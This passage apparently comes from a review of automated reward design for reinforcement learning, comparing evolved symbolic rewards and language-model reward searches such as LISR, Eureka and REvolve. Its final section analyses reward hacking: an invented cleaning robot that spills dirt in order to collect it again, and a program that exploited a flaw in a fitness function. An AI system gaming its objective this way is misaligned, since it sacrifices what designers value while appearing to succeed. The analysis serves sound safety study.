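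So if the designer knows exactly which agent will do the job, it is usually better to search for a policy. A reward is more useful for a range of robots with different bodies, or for one robot whose motors and software will change over the years. In those cases, the reward's inputs should exclude the agent's actions, because a reward that depends on particular actions would fail in much the same way as the transferred policies did.

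## Evolved reward expressions for neural-network agents

The agents in Hungry-Thirsty kept a table with one number for each state-action pair. A robot with a dozen continuous sensor readings has far too many states for a table, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value or a probability for each action. Genetic programming needs only a fitness score for each reward function, so in principle it works unchanged with such an agent, although the scores take far more computation and are less reliable.

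### Cost, random seeds and training algorithms

A computer that simulates a million steps per second finishes a 75,000-step life in a grid world in less than a tenth of a second. In *Beyond Scripted Search*, Li, Tan and Wang (2026) estimate that testing one reward in robotics and similar control tasks takes hours, and that a full search takes hundreds of hours. If each test took two hours, testing the 10,000 expressions of the illustrative genetic programming run would take 20,000 hours of computing, or more than two years, even with only one training run per expression instead of 30.

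The choice of reward still matters a great deal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward design, describes a batch of eight rewards for training a simulated robot arm to press a button. The same algorithm trained one network on each reward for a million steps. The networks' success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent.

Selecting rewards based on one training run each is unreliable, because the result also depends on the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and every random choice during training. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, as it did in Hungry-Thirsty, but with a neural network each extra run can take hours.

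The reward must also suit the training algorithm. Multiplying every reward by ten makes no difference to a Q-learning agent whose table starts at zero, since all its values grow tenfold and keep the same order. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, maximises reward plus a weight α times the randomness of the agent's actions. If α is fixed, multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so the agent explores less. An evolved expression can easily produce rewards in the thousands, and it may train a worse agent than the same formula on a different scale.

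One way to reduce the computation is to evolve only part of the reward function. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept three reward terms fixed, for agency, novelty and reactivity, and evolved only how their weights change during training, so the method can't invent new terms. On a grid task in which the agent needs a key to open a door, the best of four evolutionary algorithms improved mean performance by about 11.4 per cent over the task reward alone.

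### LISR

In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues evolved whole reward expressions for neural-network agents. They write that nobody had previously used symbolic regression, the evolution of formulas, to optimise a reinforcement learning algorithm's reward. They overlook Niekum's work from ten years earlier, though Niekum's agents did not use neural networks.

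Sheikh and colleagues' system, LISR (Learned Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards), has two populations of 25 members each. The first consists of symbolic learners, each a neural network paired with a reward tree. The trees take the agent's observations and action as inputs and combine them with arithmetic, trigonometric functions, comparisons and an "if" operator. The trees are limited to three layers of operations, though the paper's printed example nests operations more deeply, so one layer may contain several. In the second population, evolution directly changes the weights of policy networks, which never learn from a reward.

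Each generation goes through these steps:

1. Every evolved policy plays an episode. The system adds up the environment's rewards to get the policy's fitness, and stores each step in a replay buffer that both populations share.
2. The best evolved policies survive. Crossover and mutation of network weights produce the rest.
3. Every symbolic learner draws a batch of stored steps from the buffer, uses its own tree to calculate a reward for each, and trains its network on those rewards.
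4. Every symbolic learner plays an episode, which gives its fitness and adds more steps to the buffer.
5. The trees of the best symbolic learners survive, and crossover and mutation produce new ones.
6. The system ranks all the policies from both populations and picks a champion.

The symbolic learners never receive the environment's rewards step by step. The search uses only the total reward for each episode, even when the environment supplies a dense reward.

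The shared buffer reduces the amount of simulation needed to test a reward, because 25 trees in LISR can each assign their own reward to the same stored step, while each simulated step in the nested search serves only one expression. But the published algorithm creates the networks once, at the start, and does not reset them when a tree changes. A new tree may therefore get credit for what a network learned under an older one, a problem that restarting the learner avoids.

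### Results by environment

Sheikh and colleagues tested LISR on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with SAC as the training algorithm, five random seeds and 150 million frames per task. On four tasks with discrete actions, they used a variant of the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network. They compared LISR with each of its populations alone and with Curiosity, a method that rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly. Unlike LISR, Curiosity also received the environment's dense rewards.

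| Task | Symbolic rewards alone | Evolved policies alone | LISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper (MuJoCo) | Failed | Effective | Clearly the best |
| Swimmer (MuJoCo) | Failed | Effective, and slightly faster than LISR | Effective |
| LunarLander, Amidar | Worse than LISR | Worse than LISR | The best |
| PixelCopter | Maximum performance | Worse than LISR | The best |
| Catcher | Maximum performance | Worse than LISR | Level with Curiosity |

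PixelCopter, in which the agent steers a helicopter between obstacles, and Catcher are simple games with few state variables. The paper is inconsistent about which tasks were solved only with symbolic rewards. Its text names these two games, but a chart caption names the Atari tasks, which in the paper include LunarLander and Amidar.

Curiosity failed on all four MuJoCo tasks, which is surprising because SAC normally learns these tasks from the dense reward alone. The failure suggests that the Curiosity agents were badly set up, so beating them is weak evidence for symbolic rewards.

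Sheikh and colleagues also tested LISR on short scenarios in a football simulator and compared it with published results for IMPALA, a large-scale training system that used dense rewards. LISR, IMPALA and evolved policies alone all learned to score into an empty goal in under five million steps. IMPALA did better with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper, but LISR came fairly close.

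### Which part of LISR did the work

On the MuJoCo tasks, symbolic rewards alone failed, evolved policies alone did reasonably well, and LISR, which combines the two, usually did best. Sheikh and colleagues conclude that the discovered rewards made the difference, since the symbolic learners are what LISR adds to evolved policies.

The symbolic learners add both reward expressions and networks that train by gradient descent. Through the shared buffer, these networks also learn from the experience of the evolved policies. If an evolved policy learns to run, the buffer fills with examples of running, and a symbolic learner can train on behaviour that its own reward might never have produced. The champion can come from either population. None of the three baselines separates the effect of the rewards from these other factors. A version of LISR with random trees that never evolve, or with trees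 that always return zero, would have done so.

PixelCopter and Catcher are better evidence because the symbolic learners succeeded in those games without evolved policies. But the system still picked its champion from a population by score, so a good champion doesn't prove that its reward was informative. A stronger test would train new networks from scratch on one finished expression.

### Evolved shaping for CartPole

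Sabína Gulčíková's master's thesis from Brno, *Evolutionary Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, includes tests of that kind on CartPole, a standard beginner's task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The agent observes the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. It receives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart leaves the track or 500 steps have passed.

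Gulčíková evolved an expression in these four variables and added it to the task reward. Each candidate got a new agent and a shortened training run of 100,000 steps. The fitness of an expression f was

$$\text{fitness}(f)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t-\lambda_{\text{domain}}\,P_{\text{domain}}(f)-\lambda_{\text{const}}\,P_{\text{const}}(f)$$

The sum is the reward accumulated during training, so an agent that learns early scores higher than one that performs well only at the end. The first penalty applies when f returns values outside 0 to 1, and the second when f is almost constant. Gulčíková wanted to discourage catastrophic forgetting, in which an agent learns the task and then loses the skill. The formula has no separate term for this, but forgetting lowers the sum. If the sum included the evolved reward, an expression could raise its own fitness by returning larger rewards. The thesis describes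 tracking performance by episode length, which would prevent this.

The main experiments used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves its policy in small steps and learns only from fresh experience. With the evolved reward, the agent mastered CartPole within 20,000 steps, about 15 times faster than without shaping, and then stayed at the maximum score. It also outperformed an agent trained with Gulčíková's handwritten reward, 1 − (|θ/0.2095| + |x/2.4|)/2, which is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is centred.

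The search budget was 75,000 evaluations of 100,000 steps each, or 7.5 billion steps. The evolved reward saved each agent roughly 280,000 steps, so about 27,000 agents would have to use it to save as many steps as the search used. CartPole takes so little compute to simulate that this hardly matters.

### Random expressions also helped

Gulčíková included a control that LISR lacked. She generated 75,000 random expressions, tested each with the same fitness function, and kept the best, without crossover or mutation. With PPO, this reward also made early learning much faster than no shaping, but the agent sometimes lost its skill later, after long periods at the maximum.

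With DQN, the hand-written, random and evolved rewards all worked about equally well, and all three worked better than no shaping. Gulčíková suggests that DQN is less sensitive to an imperfect reward because it replays old experience. Evolving the expressions improved stability with the other algorithm but had no visible benefit with DQN. Most of the speed-up came from using a reward that varied with the state and testing candidates to discard the bad ones.

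The control is the best of 75,000 random expressions, so its success isn't evidence that a typical one helps. It also works partly because CartPole has only four inputs and short formulas suffice. In a task where good expressions are much rarer, random search might find none, and evolution could have a larger advantage. One simple task in a master's thesis, judged from smoothed learning curves, is too little evidence to tell how often that happens.

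Gulčíková then used a reward evolved in the original version to train new PPO agents in seven variants with different physics. The variants had a shorter, longer, heavier or lighter pole, a cart twice as heavy, or half or double the gravity. Agents learned the task in all seven. Without shaping, they failed to learn with a short pole or low gravity, and took 20 to 30 times as long with a light pole or high gravity.

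The transfer test compared the evolved reward only with no shaping, so the hand-written reward might have transferred just as well. Gulčíková also kept PPO's settings fixed, and suggests that the reward compensated for suboptimal settings. This fits the argument from bounded agents, but it also means that tuning PPO might have removed part of the advantage.

### Reading an evolved reward

People often give readability as a reason to evolve expressions instead of training a neural network to produce rewards. Bai and colleagues, for instance, describe genetic programming as a way to generate interpretable solutions. The expression from the transfer test supports this view:

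$$f=\theta(\theta-2\omega)=\theta^2-2\theta\omega$$

The second term is positive when the pole is swinging back towards upright and negative when it is falling further. CartPole advances in steps of 0.02 seconds, so the next angle is θ′ = θ + 0.02ω, which gives

$$-2\theta\omega=-50\,(\theta'^2-\theta^2)+0.02\,\omega^2$$

The first part on the right is the change in a potential of −50θ², so apart from discounting, the expression is close to potential-based shaping, and the agent can't accumulate reward from this part by rocking the pole back and forth. The remaining terms are small compared with the reward of 1 for each step of balancing. θ² never exceeds 0.044 before the episode ends, and 0.02ω² is only 0.02 when the pole turns at one radian per second. The formula may also explain why the reward transferred, since the goal is an upright pole whatever its length or weight.

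LISR's example is harder to read. Sheikh and colleagues print a reward from the end of training on PixelCopter, which they count as 22 operations, and contrast it with the 5,634 parameters of Curiosity's networks. In ordinary notation, with a for the action and y for the helicopter's position, the reward is

$$r=\min\Bigl(\frac{a}{10},\,z\Bigr),\qquad z=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } g=-|a-m|\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

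Here m is the smaller of cos(c) and tan(cos(d)), where c is the distance to the ceiling and d the distance to the next obstacle. The value of g is a² if y is zero or more, and q/10 if y is negative. The value of q is the largest of several quantities, including 1, the distance to the floor, and products of the helicopter's and obstacle's positions.

Sheikh and colleagues say that they cannot claim this reward is interpretable, but that it appears to rely on trigonometric transformations of positions. It doesn't. Since q is at least 1, g is always zero or positive, while −|a − m| is always zero or negative. The two can be equal only if both are zero, which requires a = 0, and then r is 0 whatever z is. In every other case z is 0. The whole expression therefore reduces to

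$$r=\min\Bigl(\frac{a}{10},\,0\Bigr)$$

The helicopter's surroundings don't affect the reward this tree produces. If the two actions are numbered 0 and 1, the reward is always zero. If one action has a negative number, the agent receives the same penalty for that action everywhere. The paper doesn't specify the numbering, and other trees in the population may have been more informative. But if the printed code is the code that ran, this tree lasted until the end of training even though it gave its network no information about the obstacles.

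The example is evidence both for and against the readability of evolved rewards. A few lines of algebra revealed a fault that did not show in the fitness scores, and nobody could find a fault that way in a network's 5,634 parameters. But the researchers who printed the expression misread it. Neither LISR's fitness function nor Gulčíková's favoured short or clear expressions, and her limit of 17 levels would allow a tree with more than 100,000 inputs. To produce readable rewards, a search has to select for them or simplify the winning expression afterwards.

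Other methods restrict the form of the reward in advance. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues learned decision-tree rewards from human preferences and found them broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses a weighted sum of terms, partly because it is easy to interpret. As with the weighted sum for Hungry-Thirsty, the designer has to supply any products of variables as terms.

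Researchers disagree about whether rewards written as ordinary program code are interpretable. *GRACE* (2025), which uses a language model and evolutionary search to infer rewards from expert demonstrations, calls its Python rewards "inherently interpretable and verifiable". *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) criticises Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes reward code, for lacking interpretability. The PixelCopter example suggests that "inherently" is too strong, because code that anyone can inspect may still mislead a reader who doesn't work through it.

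Understanding the reward is also not enough to predict the agent's behaviour, because the policy is still a neural network. In the grid-world test by Booth and colleagues, even experts often misjudged what behaviour a reward would produce.

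## Language models that write and revise reward code

Random crossover mostly produces bad rewards because it splices expressions together regardless of what the pieces mean. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code, to produce new reward programs. The model receives a description of the task and the results of earlier training runs, and returns edited reward programs. The rest of the nested search is unchanged, including selection by the trained agents' fitness.

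### What a language model changes

Genetic programming treats h and t as interchangeable symbols, whereas a language model receives meaningful variable names and usually the environment's source code. In Hungry-Thirsty, that code would show that a thirsty agent cannot eat, so a model might propose a thirst penalty in its first batch. Random crossover finds one only by luck. The model would still have to guess the size of the penalty, and the search would have to train agents to test the guess.

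A language model's edits are also more likely than random changes to leave a working program. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, argue that when the parts of a program depend closely on each other, even small random changes tend to break it. The Push language is designed to avoid this problem, but a language model can write ordinary Python and correct it after an error message.

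Using a language model makes the search depend on the model and its prompt. The model needs a written description of the task, which genetic programming does not, and an inaccurate description can mislead it about what to reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports finding inaccurate task descriptions during its experiments.

### Eureka

The best-known early system is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 in the following loop:

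1. GPT-4 receives the task description and the environment's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains an agent on each reward that runs without errors.
3. The fitness function scores the agents, and the search keeps the best reward of the batch.
4. A script summarises that reward's training run, listing the value of each reward term and the fitness at several points.
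5. GPT-4 receives the best reward and the summary, and writes 16 new versions.

A five-round search generates 80 reward functions. Ma and colleagues ran the search five times per task, for a total of 400 reward functions per task, compared with 10,000 in the illustrative genetic programming run.

The summary in step 4 gives the model more information than a single score. It can show, for example, that one term hardly changes during training, which may mean that the agent cannot influence it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the fitness, the average normalised score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

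One of their printed examples shows the kinds of edit that GPT-4 made to a reward for turning an object in a robot hand. It changed a constant from 20 to 30, rewrote the term for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The first draft had rewarded the hand for keeping its fingertips away from the object, and the rewrite corrected this. But the new penalty also looks wrong. It is

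$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}\quad\text{for } \omega>0.5,$$

where ω is the object's speed of rotation. The penalty is almost 0.2 just above the threshold and only 0.016 at a speed of 1, so the agent loses less by spinning the object faster. Edits that look sensible can still contain mistakes, which is why the search has to test them by training.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the IsaacGym benchmark and 20 that require two robot hands. Its rewards beat those the benchmarks' designers wrote on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. The researchers used PPO settings tuned for the human rewards, which favoured those rewards. But Eureka's reward was selected as the best of 400 using the same measure as the final test, while each human reward was a single published version. In a smaller experiment, a search that started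 from the human reward outperformed both the human reward and the ordinary search.

Niekum and colleagues evolved programs without a template, although Ma and colleagues describe this and other earlier evolutionary searches as tuning only the parameters of a given template. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object that Eureka is a greedy search, not an evolutionary one, because it revises only the best reward, discards the others and never combines two parents.

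A language model may also have memorised a good reward from its training data. Ma and colleagues note that their benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. Hazra and colleagues renamed the environment's variables and didn't tell GPT-4 which simulator they were using. The benchmarks and their human-written rewards have been public for years, so newer models could have learned from them.

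### Four systems from 2026

Three of the main systems from 2026 change how the search uses its past results. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store every reward in a tree, with each revision attached to the reward it came from. To choose the next reward to revise, the search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child c of the current node p with the highest value of

$$\frac{Q(c)-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log(N(p)+1)}{N(c)}}+\sigma(v(c))\right)$$

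Q(c) reflects the fitness of the reward and its best descendants. N counts visits, so the square-root term favours less-visited branches. The last term uses v, the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert agent. λ shrinks over time, which shifts the search from exploring to refining. The model then makes one of five kinds of edit, such as changing only the weights or adding terms from another high-scoring reward.

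*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs, and the Evolver combines two good rewards. In the second round the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates, and by the fifth it writes none. The roles did lead to different behaviour, with the Explorer's rewards averaging a score of 4.9 on one task and the Guardian's 18.8. Gradually shifting work between roles did better than a fixed split, raising success at a pen-handling task from 73 to 90 per cent. *MLREF* (2026) takes the reuse of old material further by storing separate reward modules that later rounds can use again.

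Li and colleagues remove most of the fixed rules. In their system, ARBO, a language model works as an agent with file and search tools. It can look up any earlier reward, training curve or error message, keeps its own notes, and decides what to try next. It cannot change the recorded results or run the evaluation itself. The one remaining fixed rule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts over.

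Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, reduce the cost of testing instead. Their robot has to cross a space with up to 20 moving people, and the search tests rewards in three stages:

- In the first stage, no agent trains. The search has 100 recorded scenarios with ten robot paths each. It ranks the paths by a simple rule, with success best and collision worst, and checks how closely each candidate reward gives the same ranking. Eight candidates evolve this way for ten generations.
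- In the second, each candidate trains a small network for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises it. This happens 16 times, which makes 128 short runs.
- In the third, the candidates train full networks for ten million steps in each of three rounds, which makes at most 24 long runs.

The first stage automates the kind of check that Knox and colleagues made by hand on driving rewards.

The table compares each system with its strongest automated alternative. The normalised score is 0 for an agent trained on the sparse reward and 1 for one trained on the human-written reward.

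| Study | Tasks | Automated baselines | Rewards tested per search | Result against best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 7 IsaacGym, 10 two-handed | Eureka, REvolve | 80 on IsaacGym, 512 on two-handed tasks | IsaacGym score 2.68 against 2.03 (REvolve), using GPT-4o |
| Chang and colleagues | 6 IsaacGym, 8 two-handed | Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent | 80 | IsaacGym score 2.49 against 2.15 (RF-Agent) |
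| Li and colleagues | 10 two-handed, 4 walking, 4 traffic, 1 power grid | Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, ShinkaEvolve | 72 for walking, 128 for the rest | Two-handed success 92% against 79% (Eureka) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Crowd navigation | Eureka, CARD | At most 24 full training runs, plus cheaper tests | Success 93.2% against 91.4% (CARD) |

The normalised averages depend heavily on one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, the human reward scored 0.11 on this task and the sparse reward 0.04. Dividing by the small difference between them turns RF-Agent's 0.79 into a normalised score of almost 11, while its other six scores lie between 1.0 and 2.1. Without this task, the GPT-4o averages are about 1.34 for RF-Agent, 1.19 for Eureka and 1.11 for REvolve. Leaving it out also shrinks the lead of Chang and colleagues' method over RF-Agent, to 1.36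 against 1.26.

The search method also mattered less with a better language model. With the cabinet again excluded, RF-Agent scored about 1.25 and Eureka 0.83 when using the weaker GPT-4o-mini, a gap of roughly 0.4. With GPT-4o, the gap was 0.15. Both language models date from 2024, so the gap may be even smaller with current ones.

Li and colleagues report a gain of 29.9 per cent on the two-handed tasks over the average of the five baselines. The gain over the best baseline, Eureka, is about 16 per cent. ARBO had its largest advantage on the power grid, where most baselines didn't complete a single scenario. On traffic signals, where the agent gets feedback at every step, ARBO finished slightly below the baselines' average. It also needs a capable language model, and achieved almost no gain with one that lacked step-by-step reasoning.

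In crowd navigation, the human-written reward gave a success rate of 89.4 per cent. EvoNav's reward reached 90.1 per cent after the first stage, 92.9 after the second and 93.2 after the third, so most of the gain came from the short training runs in the second stage. The third stage reduced collisions from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent but increased timeouts from 1.4 to 2.3 per cent. The final agent also intruded more on the paths people were about to take, scoring 7.71 for intrusion compared with 4.18 under the human-written reward. The method assumes that tests that need little compute rank rewards in roughly the same order as full training. Zhao and colleagues support this by showing that the scores in each stage have similar distributions. However, two sets of scores can have the same distribution and still rank the rewards in opposite orders.

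The studies disagree about which older method is best. RF-Agent beat Eureka in Gao and colleagues' tests, but Eureka beat RF-Agent by 79 per cent to 71 on the two-handed tasks in Li and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different language models and budgets, and each ran its own versions of its rivals' methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reimplemented six published methods in one framework and gave them equal amounts of policy training. The automated version of REvolve did best overall, and none of the others consistently beat the rest.

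### How much evolution adds

A simple alternative to all these methods is to ask the language model for many independent first drafts of the reward code, train an agent on each, and keep the best. If this works as well, the gain comes from the model's knowledge and selection, not from evolution.

Ma and colleagues compared 32 first-draft rewards with two rounds of 16, and the two rounds gave better rewards on both benchmarks. Budget experiments by Chang and colleagues also favoured multiple rounds. Twenty rewards spread over five rounds produced 60 per cent success at the pen-handling task, while 16 from a single round produced 39 per cent. The four extra rewards are probably too few to explain the difference.

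Evolution had a much larger advantage in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), where the search chose the agent's observations as well as its reward. On two grid-world tasks, 30 independent drafts had average success rates of 2.1 and 0.8 per cent, while the best evolved designs reached 97 and 76 per cent. Comparing an average with a best result exaggerates the difference, but even the best of the 30 drafts fell far short of the evolved designs. This is strong evidence for evolution if the evolutionary search tested a similar number of designs.

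*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) used smaller budgets and had mixed results:

| Task | One draft | Best of three drafts | Repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 58.3% | 92.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 31.2% | 60.1% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 15.8% | 24.3% | 24.3% |

Choosing the best of three drafts achieved 87 per cent of the improvement seen with revision on DoorKey, about half on KeyCorridor and all of it on UnlockPickup. Revision can add a lot, but some of its apparent benefit comes from trying more than one reward.

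These comparisons count rewards, although a language model processes more text to evolve a reward than to write a first draft. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) argues for counting tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to be edited and part of the search's history, so each proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent draft used 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

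Oved and colleagues recalculated the results of 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with equal token budgets. On four of the tasks, all three methods beat independent drafts by 5 per cent or less. On the fifth, a geometry problem where repeated edits kept improving a good program, they won by 23 to 28 per cent.

Counting tokens instead of programs explains only part of this result. With equal numbers of programs, evolution already led by no more than 6 per cent in those 12 combinations. Its average lead over all 15 fell only from 9 to 7 per cent when the researchers counted tokens. These figures exclude a program that scored five times the baseline by exploiting a flaw in the fitness function. At the largest budget the researchers could compare, evolution was still improving, whereas drafts had nearly stopped improving on most tasks.

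None of the five tasks was reward design, where training an agent usually costs far more than writing the program. Let a first draft cost 1 unit, an evolutionary edit 6, and a training run T. For the same total cost, independent drafting can test

$$\frac{T+6}{T+1}$$

times as many rewards as evolution. If training costs no more than a draft, this is 3.5 times as many, so counting tokens makes a large difference. If training costs 100 times as much, it is only 1.05 times as many. Li and colleagues count rewards for this reason, because policy training dominates the cost of their searches. For a robot hand that takes hours to train, the comparisons with equal numbers of rewards are close to fair. For CartPole, they could favour evolution considerably.

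Elaborate evolutionary methods may not improve results, even where revision does. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices and found that only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and showing the model its last four attempts. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjusted the weights, which a numerical optimiser could do without a language model. The researchers then made a few simple changes to RDA, an existing method that revises only its best reward. The version that ranked rewards by the benchmark's own measure outperformed REvolve, so a search can do well without a population or crossover.

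### Human judgement as the fitness function

All these searches need a fitness function, and some goals are hard to put into a formula. Hazra and colleagues give the example of comfortable, sensible driving, and argue that anyone who could write a good fitness function for such a task could write the reward just as easily. That goes too far, because a good fitness function can be too sparse to serve as a reward. But writing a fitness function is a real problem for driving style, which people recognise more easily than they can define.

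In REvolve, people judge the trained agents instead. An evaluator watches two 30- to 40-second videos, each showing a different agent, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The system converts these choices into Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, and uses them as fitness. Evaluators also tick boxes to say what was good or needs improvement, and GPT-4 receives this feedback when it revises the reward. REvolve divides the rewards into 13 groups, which occasionally exchange members, and keeps a new reward if its rating is at least its group's average. GPT-4 either changes one term of a parent reward or combines the best terms of two parents. In the driving task, using both operations worked better than using either alone.

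Hazra and colleagues tested REvolve on driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand. Each search ran for seven generations of 16 rewards, and ten evaluators judged 20 pairs each per generation. A new set of evaluators then compared the final agents. REvolve's agents ranked first among the trained agents in all three tasks. In driving, REvolve scored 1575, compared with 1586 for a human driver and 1499 for a version of Eureka that also used human judgements. On the usual Elo scale, the 76-point gap between REvolve and Eureka means people would prefer REvolve's driving about 61 per cent of the time.

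The researchers also scored the agents with formulas they had written for each task. Agents from the human-guided search scored higher than those from the automated version of REvolve, even though the automated version had used these formulas as its fitness function. The evaluators' comments may have given GPT-4 more information about what to fix than the training statistics did. But each generation in the driving task took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, so the researchers ran only two random seeds, and the differences may be partly due to chance.

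Ma and colleagues also found that people's preferences can differ from a formula's scores. They had a person describe in words how a simulated humanoid's running should improve, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting agent ran somewhat slower than the one from the ordinary search, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

Human judgement removes the need for a formula, but the ratings are noisy. If the 200 comparisons in a generation involve only the 16 new agents and cover them evenly, each agent appears in 25. An average agent's measured win rate then has a standard error of 10 percentage points around 50 per cent, so a single generation can't reliably distinguish it from an agent that people prefer 60 per cent of the time. More comparisons would reduce the noise but take more of people's time in every generation.

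People may also disagree about what they want. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task, but at only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. Averaging evaluators' ratings hides such disagreements, and different evaluators might have led the search to a different reward.

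More comparisons can't correct an error that all the evaluators share. A half-minute clip will rarely show an accident that happens once an hour, and some important quantities are invisible on video. In the same study, human ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks, but at only 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient. One likely reason is that viewers can't see how hard the robot is pressing. If the search relies on their judgement alone, it can keep a reward that leads to painful pressure as long as the movement looks gentle.

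## When the fitness function misses what the designer wants

The agent's reward usually differs from the fitness function, since finding a different reward is the purpose of the search. It is an error, however, if the fitness function differs from the designer's objective.

An agent's reward can differ from the fitness function without causing harm, as long as the agent behaves well. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the designer valued eating fish, but the best reward for some lifetimes penalised the agent for doing so. The agent still earned more fitness than it would have with the task reward. If a reward leads to low fitness, selection removes it.

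Nothing in the search corrects the fitness function in the same way. If the fitness function leaves out something the designer cares about, an agent that damages that thing can still get the highest score.

### A robot that spills dirt

Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a clever agent judged by how much dirt it cleans up will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) has a similar example of a robot that makes work for itself to earn more reward. The following example uses invented numbers to show how a reward search could produce such a robot.

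Suppose a robot lives for 1,000 steps in a room with 20 units of dirt, and no more dirt arrives. The robot can move, vacuum up one unit per step from the square it is on, and empty its bin onto the floor. The dirt is scattered, so collecting all of it takes 160 steps. The designer wants a clean floor but defines fitness as the number of units collected. The search compares two rewards:

- Reward A gives 1 for each unit collected and −1 for each unit emptied onto the floor.
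- Reward B gives 1 for each unit collected and 0.5 for emptying a full bin.

Under reward A, the robot loses more by emptying its bin than it gains by vacuuming up the heap. Emptying the bin gives −20 at once, while vacuuming gives 1 per step for 20 steps, a discounted total of only 18 with γ = 0.99. A robot that has learned this leaves its bin alone once the floor is clean. Under reward B, the robot repeatedly empties the bin and spends 20 steps vacuuming up the heap. Each round takes 21 steps, so the remaining 840 steps allow 40 rounds.

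| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Units collected (fitness) | 20 | 820 |
| Average units of dirt on the floor | 1.7 | 10.1 |

The search keeps reward B, although it leaves the floor six times as dirty.

The task reward, which gives 1 per unit collected and nothing else, also makes spilling the best policy. But emptying the bin earns nothing by itself, so a robot with that reward might take a long time to discover this policy. Like the thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty, the bonus in reward B encourages a step that adds no fitness but makes more fitness possible. Reward search is good at finding such bonuses, whether they lead to a useful skill or an exploit.

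Subtracting spilled dirt from the fitness may not fix the problem. If the designer subtracts 0.9 for each unit spilled, reward B still scores higher, 100 to 20. If the designer subtracts 1, both rewards score 20 and the search favors neither. Reward A scores higher only if the designer subtracts more than 1 or uses a different measure, such as the average amount of dirt on the floor.

### Why a better search can produce a worse agent

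The example follows a general argument:

1. The search selects rewards by fitness alone.
2. The fitness function omits something the designer values.
3. Some reward in the search set trains the agent to gain fitness by sacrificing what the fitness function omits.
4. A more thorough search is more likely to find such a reward.

If all four premises hold, improving the search can make the final agent worse. Each premise is open to objection.

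In the searches described so far, selection depends on fitness alone unless people act as judges. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) makes the same point about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model evolves programs. AlphaEvolve optimises whatever the scoring code measures, so an apparently perfect score may only mean that the tests were weak. A designer can still watch the winning agent, read its reward function and reject it. When a language model proposes the rewards, it is also given a description of the task, which may make it less likely to propose a bonus for emptying the bin onto the floor. These checks help only with faults that the designer or the model recognises.

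Some fitness functions omit nothing important. For a chess program, the share of games won covers nearly everything the designer wants. An omission is also harmless if the agent can't affect what is omitted, or if what is omitted improves along with fitness. If the cleaning robot had no way to empty its bin, collecting more dirt would always mean a cleaner floor. Omissions are harder to avoid for a robot that works among people, because noise, force, breakages and privacy may all matter.

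Even if an exploit exists, the search set may contain no reward that would lead the agent to learn it, or the agent may be unable to learn it. A cleaning robot that lived for only 160 steps would score 20 with either reward. Giving the robot a longer life or a better learning algorithm removes this protection.

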